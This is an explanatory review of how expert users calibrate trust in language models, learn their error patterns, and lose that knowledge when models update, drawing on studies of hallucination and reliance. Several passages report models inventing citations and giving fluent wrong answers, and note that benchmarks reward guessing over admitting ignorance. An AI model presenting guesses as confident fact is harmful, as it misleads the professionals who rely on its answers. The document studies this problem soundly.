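# How domain experts learn where language models err, and whether that knowledge survives model updates

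## Trust, reliance and the pattern of a model's errors

Lawyers, physicians, scientists and other specialists who use language models in their own fields learn over time which kinds of answer they can accept and which they have to check. What they learn is specific to the model they have been using. A model update, whether a new named version or an unannounced revision under the same name, can change where the errors occur.

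Suppose a lawyer has used one model for six months. She has compared dozens of its contract summaries with the contracts and found very few errors, but when she looked up the court decisions it cited, several didn't exist. So she now skims the summaries and looks up every citation. Then her firm switches to a new version with the same interface and a similar writing style. The new version may cite cases more reliably, but it may also occasionally omit a termination clause from a summary, which the old one never did. She has no evidence yet on either point, so her checking habits are still based on the old version.

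The lawyer is a domain expert because she has professional knowledge of the field she asks about, whether or not she knows how models work.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Most of the vocabulary for describing how experts trust and rely on language models comes from research on older automation, such as autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that some agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a language model means acting on its answer. Beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A lawyer may trust a summary and still check it because her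 firm requires it, or distrust a citation and file it anyway because the deadline is in ten minutes. Researchers who measure only trust or only reliance can therefore misjudge the other.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With language models, over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones or rechecking them needlessly.

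Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add that trust should have functional specificity, meaning that it follows the capabilities of each function rather than an overall impression of the machine. This matters a great deal for a system that summarises contracts and cites cases in the same window. They also call for temporal specificity, meaning that trust should change when capabilities change. Calibrated trust in a language model therefore matches how often the current version is right on the kind of question being asked.

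People partly carry over their estimate of an AI system's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. When a participant's estimate of the system's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common.

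Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (the machine's record), process (an understanding of how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The lawyer's trust rests almost entirely on performance, since she has watched the outputs but knows almost nothing about what produces them. Lee and See note that trust with a single basis can be volatile. An update undermines the lawyer's only real basis for trust, because the record she has observed belongs to the version that was replaced.

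### The error boundary and the user's picture of it

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for what the lawyer has learned about her model. The error boundary separates the inputs a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function that takes an input *x* and the model's output *h(x)* and returns true or false, depending on whether the output is correct. The user's mental model is her own version of that function, built from experience and hearsay. Where it differs from the real boundary, she either accepts a wrong output or overrides a correct one.

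The mental model need not use the same information as the machine. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a physician who knows that a patient does not take his medication, a fact missing from the electronic record that a classifier uses for its prediction. Conversely, two cases that look alike to the physician may differ in a recorded trend that she never sees, so the classifier will seem to fail at random.

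With language models, the boundary is blurred even for a fixed question, because the answer can change each time the question is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. For most purposes, it is better to think of the boundary as a set of probabilities that the model will be right on each kind of question.

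### When to accept an answer

How high does that probability have to be before a user should accept without checking? Say that a correct answer, accepted, gains her *G*, and that a wrong answer, accepted, costs her *L*. If she declines to accept, she does the work herself and comes out at zero. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is correct. Accepting has the expected value

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

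which is greater than zero exactly when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI system named Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and neither earned nor lost money if they worked out the answer themselves. Accepting the advice therefore paid off on average only when its chance of being correct was above 16/(4 + 16), or 80%. If an error lost 99 times what correct advice gained, that threshold would rise to 99%, which is roughly the standard a lawyer might apply to a citation in a court filing.

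The zero for doing the work oneself is a simplification. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived a more general rule. They set the gain from a correct decision at 1 and the penalty for a wrong one at *β*, let *λ* stand for the cost in effort of solving the task oneself, and let *a* be the person's own chance of solving it correctly. Accepting is then the better choice when the chance of correctness is at least

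*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*).

For a person who never errs (*a* = 1) and whose effort offsets the full value of a correct answer (*λ* = 1), this reduces to the simple rule, *β*/(1 + *β*). The derivation assumes that the system reports an accurate confidence figure. Users of language models normally see no such figure, so they have to estimate *p* from their own mental model, and how useful the rule is to them depends on the quality of that mental model.

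### Knowing the error rate and knowing the errors

A user can know how often a model is wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the lawyer's model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The answers are 60 contract summaries, 57 of them right, and 40 citations, 23 of them right. The payoffs are the same as in the assembly-line game: 4 for accepting a right answer, −16 for accepting a wrong one, and 0 for anything she works out herself.

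| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 answers picked at random | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| Accepts summaries, works out citations herself | 57 | 3 | 180 |
| Accepts exactly the right answers | 80 | 0 | 320 |

The user in the second row knows the model's exact accuracy and accepts as many answers as are correct, but she picks them at random, so on average she gains nothing. The user in the third row could have only a vague idea of the overall accuracy. Just by distinguishing summaries from citations, she gains more than half of what she would if she knew which answers were correct.

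An update then raises the model's overall accuracy to 85 in 100, with 38 of the 40 citations right but only 47 of the 60 summaries. If the lawyer still accepts summaries without checking them, she accepts 47 right ones and 13 wrong ones and ends at −20. Her result falls by 200 even though the model is more accurate overall, because the new version gets some summaries wrong that the old version got right, and she doesn't catch those errors.

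Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this distinction to measure reliance in experiments. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI system's recommendation when it differs from her own decision. They then divide the gap between her score and an ideal decision-maker's into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two, they compute the best score anyone could reach at her actual reliance level. The difference between that score and hers is discrimination loss. In the table, the second user's entire shortfall of 320 is discrimination loss.

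Guo and colleagues applied the method to a crowdsourced experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants followed the advice somewhat too often, but the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. If this holds more widely, telling users to trust a system more or less in general will do little to help them. However, the participants were crowd workers, and the reanalysis covers only one task of this type.

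*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness with language models. The study recruited 122 people in the United States online, most of them without specialist knowledge. They read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, which are now several generations old, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The study measured how well they told right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, but correcting that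 alone would have left them almost as unable to pick out the wrong answers.

### Why wrong answers read like right ones

Part of the difficulty is that a model's false statements are usually as fluent as its true ones. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, trace this to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. It learns spelling and grammar well this way, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has seen it once or never can still produce a date in perfect form. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after this stage is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the second stage, developers tune the model to give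 useful answers. This could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests that developers tune towards give that reply no credit. Of ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine gave it none, so on those a guess always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings rewards the confident tone.

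Researchers disagree about whether such errors can ever disappear. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a mathematical argument that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues argue that a system would make no false statements if it looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know". Both can be correct, because a system that declines to answer avoids a false statement without matching the truth. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. This applies the acceptance rule to the model. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a penalty of 4 points gives a threshold of 80%.

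Citations are especially prone to this kind of error. Their format is highly regular, but their details (names, volume, page, year) are nearly arbitrary and, for an obscure decision, rarely appear in any text. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible answer, but none gave the correct title or year.

A fabricated citation refers to a work or court decision that does not exist, while an unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for, such as a judgment on limitation periods cited as authority on damages. A clerk with no legal training can detect a fabricated citation in a minute by searching a legal database. An unsupported citation passes that search, so someone has to open the judgment, find the relevant passage and understand it. A lawyer who has learned only to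 confirm that cases exist will miss the error.

### What domain knowledge supplies

The expert has an advantage here because she can read the judgment. She knows where to find it, what a court of that level could plausibly have held, and how much the point matters. The participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues mostly had no comparable way to check the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

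In the general acceptance rule, domain knowledge raises *a*, the user's own accuracy, and often lowers *λ*, the effort of working the answer out. Both changes make checking more worthwhile, which raises the threshold for accepting the model's answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the gain from a right one, a lawyer who would be right 98% of the time, with effort equal to half that gain, should accept the model's answer only when it has more than an 88% chance of being right. A layperson who would be right 60% of the time, with twice the effort, should accept it above 40%.

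Professional training helps much less with estimating the remaining quantity, the chance that the model is right. An expert may notice a problem when she reads an answer closely, but she has to decide beforehand which answers to read closely, and for that she needs to know the model. Her sense of which questions are hard comes from people, and a model's errors may not follow the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which a small child could answer, and it returned 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate steps before answering, counts letters reliably, but expertise in spelling would not have told a user which of the two models she was using.

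## How users learn from experience where a model fails

The lawyer began looking up every citation after she found a few that didn't exist. Bansal and colleagues describe this kind of learning as a repeating cycle. For each case, the AI system recommends an answer, which may be wrong. The person accepts or overrides it, gains or loses from the outcome, and adjusts her mental model of the system before the next case.

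Users of a language model often never find out whether an answer was right. A lawyer who looks up a citation learns within a minute whether the case exists. If she accepts a summary without comparing it with the contract, she learns of a mistake only if it causes trouble months later. She therefore learns mostly from the answers she chose to check. If she stops checking summaries because the first thirty were fine, her view of their accuracy stays as it was when she stopped.

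Users also learn slowly from checking when errors are rare. If a model is right with probability *p* on some kind of question, the chance that *n* checks in a row find no error is *p*ⁿ. In the earlier example, 23 of 40 citations were right, so ten checks would find no error less than 1% of the time. For summaries, 57 of 60 were right, so ten checks would find no error about 60% of the time. A lawyer who needs to be 99% sure of each answer would have to see about 300 correct answers in a row before she could rule out an error rate of 1% or more with the usual 95% confidence. Few people check that many answers of one kind before the model changes.

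### Learning when Marvin is wrong

Bansal and colleagues designed the assembly-line game with the simulated adviser Marvin to isolate this learning. They ran it on CAJA, their open-source platform, which lets researchers set exactly where the adviser fails. Which objects counted as defective was random, so practice could not make workers better at spotting defects themselves. Workers could only accept Marvin's advice or press a "compute" button to get the right answer, so they had to learn when Marvin was wrong to earn a high score.

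Each version of the game had 25 crowd workers. The researchers measured regret, which is the difference between what a worker earned in a round and what she would have earned had she known Marvin's error boundary. Average regret fell over the rounds, so workers did learn. However, Bansal and colleagues had discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who clicked at random. That filter probably also removed some who tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

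One worker's record shows her gradually learning that Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After losing 16 cents on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost money on them several times before she learned to override those too. She began to treat every small circle as suspect only after another mistake on a red one. She made most of her mistakes before round 45 and very few afterwards.

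Her first rule was too narrow because it included a colour that had nothing to do with the errors. People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust all small shapes when only small circles fail. The narrow rule is more expensive under these payoffs, since each missed error costs 16 cents and each needless override gives up only 4. A lawyer who catches one invented decision from a state appeals court could make either mistake. She might check only state appeals decisions from then on, or stop using the model for anything involving case law.

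How fast do people revise? Biswas and colleagues compared their lay participants with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence. The simulated AI system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images, and participants saw the correct answer after each of ten trials per task. For a person who starts with an estimate *m* of the system's accuracy, and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen *n* answers, the next answer should move the estimate by

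(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + 1),

where *f* is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 80% with the firmness of nine earlier answers should drop 8 points after an error, to 72%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave her at 76%.

That estimate is a single figure for a whole task. Users' overall trust in a model seems to follow its accuracy fairly well. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with AI advice. They trusted an accurate model more than an inaccurate one, and their trust in the accurate one grew over time. Learning which cases the model gets wrong is harder, and the difficulty depends on the pattern of the errors.

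### Three properties of an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues varied three things in the game. The first was parsimony, meaning how short a description of the errors can be. Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one, such as red squares. But when Marvin failed on only one kind, adding another feature to the description raised scores, because "small red squares" covers fewer objects than "red squares" and so Marvin was wrong less often.

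The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin failed. In the basic game, it was wrong about every object of the bad kind and right about everything else. When it was right about 15% or 30% of the bad kind, workers still improved with practice, but they found it harder to trust Marvin when it was right. But when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the bad kind and 15% of all other objects, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50% throughout.

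The incentives may partly explain that failure. A worker who accepts Marvin's advice only on the good kind of object earns 4 cents each time if Marvin never errs there. If Marvin errs 15% of the time, she loses 16 cents on each error and earns on average just 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). She therefore has less to gain from finding the pattern, and she loses money fairly often even when she follows it correctly.

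The last property was the number of features a worker could see, which Bansal and colleagues call dimensionality. Scores generally fell as this number rose, perhaps because workers had more possible explanations for each 16-cent loss. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 different rules that combine two of them, while six features allow 60.

### Language models on the same three measures

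The best recent evidence from a professional field on whether models' errors follow a simple pattern looks encouraging at first. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in February 2026 on 100 multiple-choice questions, each asked in English and Turkish. The models gave 977 correct answers out of 1,000. The 23 errors fell on only 12 of the questions, and two questions produced 10 of the errors.

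One of the two questions was how likely a woman is to carry the gene variant for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease that mainly affects boys. Her mother is a carrier, so her own chance starts at 1/2, but she has three healthy sons. If she were a carrier, each son would have had a 1/2 chance of being healthy, so the chance of three healthy sons would be 1/8. If she were not, it would be almost 1. Bayes' rule combines these figures into a carrier risk of 1/9. The other question was which human chromosome is the smallest. Every wrong answer was chromosome 22, which is traditionally taught as the smallest, although sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 is smaller.

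Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues conclude that the errors cluster in multi-step probability calculations and in facts that science has revised. A geneticist could easily remember to check both. But this rule rests largely on one question of each type, and the researchers describe their error analysis as exploratory. The other 13 errors were spread over ten questions. The models got each of the two hard questions right half the time, so the geneticist could use the rule to judge where errors are likelier, but not to identify which answers are wrong. If real questions resembled these, she would see an error in only about one of every 43 answers, which would give her little to learn from.

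A single set of answers can't show how consistent a model is. In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same clerical task three times. Each model read a 60-question endocrinology exam and filled in eight descriptive fields for every question, including its chapter, its difficulty and the knowledge it tests. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in the runs they completed, but GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each failed to complete one of the three runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to complete two. Someone who tried one of these models only once could have concluded that it was perfect or that it was useless, depending on the run.

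Users could see those failures because the run produced nothing usable. Other inconsistencies were easier to miss. ERNIE 5.1, for example, completed all three runs but confused two columns in one of them. Qwen 3.7 returned only about 5 of the 60 questions every time, which a user would learn on the first attempt. As in the assembly-line game, consistent failure is the easiest kind to learn, even when it is severe. Some of the breakdowns came from the service around the model, such as a time limit, and users can't easily distinguish these from failures of the model itself. Extracting exam data is also very different from answering a clinical question, so the failure rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary use.

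Language models differ from Marvin most in the number of features that could matter. An object on the assembly line had a handful of visible features. A question to a language model can vary in topic, length, wording, language, the age of the facts it concerns and what came earlier in the conversation, and nobody tells the user which of these matter. Experiments can rule some out. In the genetics study, accuracy was 98.0% in English and 97.4% in Turkish, and the researchers concluded that the two were equivalent to within 5 percentage points. That margin is more than twice the overall error rate, so a modest difference could still exist.

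### Which clues people pick up

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the many possible clues people learn to use. The study involved 45 crowd workers and Whisper, a system that translates speech. Participants saw short passages of spoken French with Whisper's English translation, sentence by sentence, and a question about the passage. For each sentence, they could keep Whisper's translation or request a professional one. A separate language model, Mistral-7B, then answered the question from the resulting text. A right answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence sent to the professional, and a wrong answer lost the participant 6. To score well, participants had to identify the sentence, usually just one, whose mistranslation would lead to a wrong answer.

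Over 16 passages, regret fell for participants with fluent or intermediate French but rose for those with basic French, as they requested more and more professional translations to avoid the penalty. All participants received the same kind of feedback on their scores, so feedback alone was not enough to lower regret. The people who learned could connect a bad result with something they had heard in the French or seen in the English. Knowledge of French was this experiment's closest equivalent to professional knowledge of a field, and the result suggests that domain knowledge helps people learn a model's weaknesses as well as catch individual errors. However, each of the three groups had only 13 to 18 members.

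Participants improved fastest on errors that left the English incomplete or unnatural, and on errors that came from unclear or similar-sounding speech. They seem to have been wary of rare words and names from the start, since those with basic or intermediate French did best on such passages overall but improved little. They did worst on errors related to topic. Few noticed that Whisper translated passages about sport less well than passages about science. Han and colleagues suggest that people didn't think about a passage's topic because it wasn't highlighted on the screen.

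This is bad news for users of language models, because the clue people learned most readily was clumsy English, which a fluent model rarely produces. Patterns that depend on the question's topic are more important to a specialist, and they were the hardest to learn here. The test of topic was weak, though, because most of the 11 passages with serious errors were about sport and most of the 5 without were about science, which left participants few chances to compare.

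Highlighting the words likely to be wrong raised the share of questions answered correctly from 65% to 70%, but average scores fell from 47 to 39 because participants sent almost anything highlighted to the professional. They were following the highlighting and had little reason to work out Whisper's weaknesses for themselves.

### Rules of thumb in real use

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users the payoffs or the right answer. From December 2024 to January 2025, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). The survey did not select for professional expertise. About a quarter of the participants were students, and five had never used a language model.

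Among the rest, 38% claimed to check everything, 51% checked selectively and 11% never checked. Seeing false answers had not made participants distrustful in general. Of these participants, 49% reported that their trust was unchanged, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Many described a rule for deciding when to check. The most common rule depended on the consequences of a mistake, so they verified a fact for a university essay but not a piece of trivia. Others relied on intuition. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct", one wrote. One participant gave a more complete rule, saying they were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed less logical.

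These rules differ in how much they depend on knowing the model. A user who checks by consequences demands more certainty when an error would do more harm, as the acceptance rule recommends. She doesn't need to know where the model fails, so the method should work as well with one version as with another. But it doesn't help her judge which of two equally important answers is more likely to be wrong. Going by feel is an attempt to judge that, but it catches only the errors that look odd, and a model's wrong answers often don't. One participant confused how certain an answer needs to be with how accurate the model is, trusting the model completely when an error would do no harm and at "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct, although the model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

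People may also describe their own checking inaccurately. Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said they verified everything, then mentioned accepting the model's summaries without checking them. This exception is easy to make because checking a summary properly means reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Specialists who have used one system for years can describe its faults in more detail. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) studied logistics experts who had worked for several years with an AI planning system that was not a language model, some of them since its introduction. The experts could clearly identify its imperfections but had come to trust it, as one would expect of people who have learned where the errors are and can work around them. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent efforts to improve the system disturbed that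 trust and made the system harder for them to understand and control.

The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. An experiment like the assembly-line game would count every such override as under-reliance, but the experts were weighing something that the system's measure of a good plan left out. Anyone who scores professionals on how often they accept correct advice first has to check whether "correct" covers everything the professionals are responsible for.

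Lawyers' accounts are closer to the language-model case. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that 85% of the public defenders interviewed, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer, doubted that AI could reliably verify research output. They cited invented material, poor handling of legal nuance and incomplete answers. A public defenders' office in New Jersey found the same three problems when it tried generative models. Noticing a missed nuance or a missing argument requires knowing what the answer should have contained, so lawyers are best placed to learn about these failures first-hand.

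### What users learn from other people

Users learn about some of a model's errors from other people. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of users knew that language models produce false but plausible statements, while 68% were aware of having encountered one. At least 14% knew about the problem without being sure they had ever seen it. A few participants first learned of it from the example in the survey, and two of them wrote that they now doubted what ChatGPT had told them before. Their views changed much more after this one example, chosen by someone else, than in the cautious adjustments that Biswas and colleagues measured.

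People also seek other opinions on particular answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people using language models for legal problems, most of whom had no legal training. In about 20% of the posts, the writer had asked a model a question and then posted its answer for others to correct or confirm. In about 10%, the writer had asked several models and compared the results.

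Comparing models' answers can miss errors, because models sometimes give the same wrong answer. In the genetics study, five questions received more than one wrong answer, and for each question the wrong answers were all the same. A user who took the carrier-risk question to a second model could have received the same wrong figure and felt reassured. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues caution that five questions are too few to show that second opinions from models are generally worthless. A colleague who works out the answer without using a model is a better check.

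Lawyers can now learn that citations need checking before they ever use a model, because the courts have made other users' mistakes unusually public. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), judges have been sanctioning lawyers and people representing themselves since late 2022 for citing authorities that don't exist or don't support the point. California requires its courts to have policies on generative AI that deal with such output, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate.

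Pooled experience of this kind can reveal errors too rare for one person to find. A single lawyer would need about 300 checks to rule out a 1% error rate, but lawyers collectively make that many in a morning. However, some errors are more likely to be reported than others. Opposing counsel can expose an invented case with a quick search, whereas the omission of a termination clause from a private contract summary will probably never appear in a judgment. Lawyers are therefore likely to hear far more about citation errors than about summary errors, whatever the true error rates. Warnings also don't reach or persuade everyone. In October 2026, a federal court was still reviewing filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, without confirming them.

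Second-hand knowledge of a model's errors also tends to lose the details of when they occurred and in which version. A lawyer who catches her own model inventing a case knows roughly when it happened and which version she was using. A warning that passes from a court order to a newsletter to a colleague may be reduced to "AI makes up cases", with no model or version named, so she can't tell whether it applies to the system she is using.

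## How people extend a few observed answers to new questions

The lawyer's own checks and her colleagues' warnings cover only a small part of what she will ask a model. For the rest, she has to predict how the model will do from answers she has already seen. For example, if it has summarised three leases correctly, she has to judge whether it will also correctly summarise a loan agreement or calculate a filing deadline.

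Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences. They call the pattern the human generalization function. Let *b*(*x*) be a person's belief that a model will answer question *x* correctly, and let *b*(*x* | *x*′) be her belief after she has seen its answer to a different question, *x*′. The function gives the second belief, and the difference

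*b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

is how far one answer has changed her expectations about the other question.

The researchers surveyed English speakers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of language model tests, on subjects ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

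When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's beliefs about the other. So they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, and used more of those in later rounds. BERT could also predict fairly well which pairs would do so, which shows that people's inferences follow a regular pattern. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a predictor given only whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60.

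A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change a belief about another question (46% versus 32%, as estimated with BERT). Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. One respondent wrote that "the LLM had a problem with an easy question".

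Such inferences appear to be more accurate when they are about people than when they are about models. In a small follow-up on school chemistry and logic puzzles, respondents saw answers from both without knowing which were which. Their confidence matched the answerer's later performance more closely when the answerer was a person, although only 15 people supplied answers.

### How a more capable model can produce more errors

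Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. She correctly concludes that the arithmetic-only model is good only for arithmetic. When she sees the broader model solve a multivariable problem, she concludes that it can do mathematics in general and gives it all 300 questions. The last column uses the payoffs from the assembly-line game, 4 for each right answer and −16 for each wrong one.

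| Model and use | Right | Wrong | Share right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-only model, used for arithmetic | 100 | 0 | 100% | 400 |
| Broader model, used for all three subjects | 200 | 100 | 67% | −800 |
| Broader model, used only for what it can do | 200 | 0 | 100% | 800 |

The broader model can do everything the arithmetic-only model can, yet its user ends up 1,200 points worse off. If a wrong answer lost no more points than a right one earned, she would do at least as well with the broader model, since it gives her 100 more right answers. The harm comes from a mistaken inference combined with the heavy penalty for errors. An update can therefore leave a user worse off even when the new version still correctly answers every question the old one did.

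Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models available around 2023. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the model's actual answers. For a user who accepts any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who requires a 99% chance, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379.

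The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. Judging by the figures, people would give both models slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People overestimated every model, and they overestimated GPT-4 only slightly more than the others. The result is also based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on simulated beliefs, so it doesn't show what anyone chose to ask GPT-4.

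### Judging a model by what people find hard

The user in the calculus example assumed that a model able to do the harder subject could also do the easier one. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this human projection, in which people treat what is difficult for humans as difficult for an AI system too.

The assumption makes sense for people. Suppose a law firm hires a trainee who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong trainee gets 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. If the trainee fails an easy task, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that she is strong from 50% to about 5% (0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 0.05). If she instead fails a hard task, the chance falls only to about 33% (0.40/(0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.33). The firm is therefore right to worry more about a mistake on an easy task. The same reasoning misleads when the tasks that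 are easy for people are not the ones easy for the model.

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict another person's. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as in predictions about a person. Their expectations also fell further after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one.

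Projection can persist after a lot of feedback. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI system, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would handle ten more problems of each kind. Using the AI system only for the hard ones would average 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using it on all of them. The share of participants who gave the AI system all 20 problems was 34% when it had a name and a human-like manner, and 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

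People also react to how strange an error looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were understandable errors that a person might make by misunderstanding the question, such as explaining where to install a car seat when a parent asked which one to buy. Others were odd, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw odd errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers are highly useful, so the odd errors revealed less about its quality than the parents assumed. A lawyer could make the same mistake by abandoning a good model after one bizarre reply, or by forgiving a worse model whose errors resemble a trainee's.

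### Where models up to 2023 failed

Projection would be a good guide if models failed mainly on questions that people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and rearranging or converting information. The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals, evasions and text that was not an answer. They also used a survey to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each question, and this percentage was the question's difficulty score.

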